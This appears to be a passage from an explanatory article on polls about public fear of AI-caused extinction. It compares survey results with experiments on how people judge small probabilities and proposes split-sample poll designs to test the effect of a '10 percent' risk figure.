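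Axios points out that many Americans were already souring on AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the AP-NORC story, said his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. When he did talk about AI killing people, he brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots try to wipe out humanity. The film gave him a vivid picture of the danger, but he attached no probability to it.

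### How the results compare with the experiments

Some of the polls fit earlier findings about how people think about extinction. In the survey that Jain describes, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up over nine in ten of those who thought it likely. This is a stronger version of the earlier finding that Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight priorities. The survey predates the warnings, so repeating it would show whether they made AI a more pressing issue for these voters.

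Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. AI Impacts had similarly found that arguments about people misusing powerful tools raised estimates of extinction risk more than arguments about AI as a hostile agent did. A listener who hears "10 percent" may therefore imagine a terrorist with an AI-designed virus when the speaker means a superintelligence that nobody can control.

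In each of the six countries polled, at least a fifth of people saw little or no risk, while some thought destruction was almost certain. Responses also varied widely in the insurance experiments, where some people ignored a 1 percent risk and others paid far too much to avoid it. But everyone in those experiments had read the same probability, while the people polled had read different things about AI, or nothing. Their disagreement may therefore have little to do with how they handle small probabilities.

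The high level of worry fits the idea that people react to dread and pay little attention to probability, but it's equally consistent with people taking the probability seriously, since a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is very alarming on almost any view. The pollsters didn't vary the number or its format, so the polls can't distinguish these explanations. They also can't test the 1-in-X effect or the difference between judging one figure and judging several.

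A stated probability can change while the hazard stays the same. In February 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 peaked near 3 percent, then fell far below 1 percent within about a week as astronomers refined its orbit. A pollster who asked the same question at the peak and after the fall could learn how closely worry follows the estimate. The result would be only a rough guide to how people react to AI warnings, because the asteroid was big enough to destroy a city but not humanity, and its probability came from orbital measurements, whereas a p(doom) comes largely from personal judgement.

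Pollsters could test whether the "10 percent" figure changes how people see the risk from AI by mentioning it to only a random half of their respondents. If Public First had split its poll this way, with about 1,030 people in each half, it would usually have detected a difference of 6 percentage points in the share who saw at least a moderate risk.
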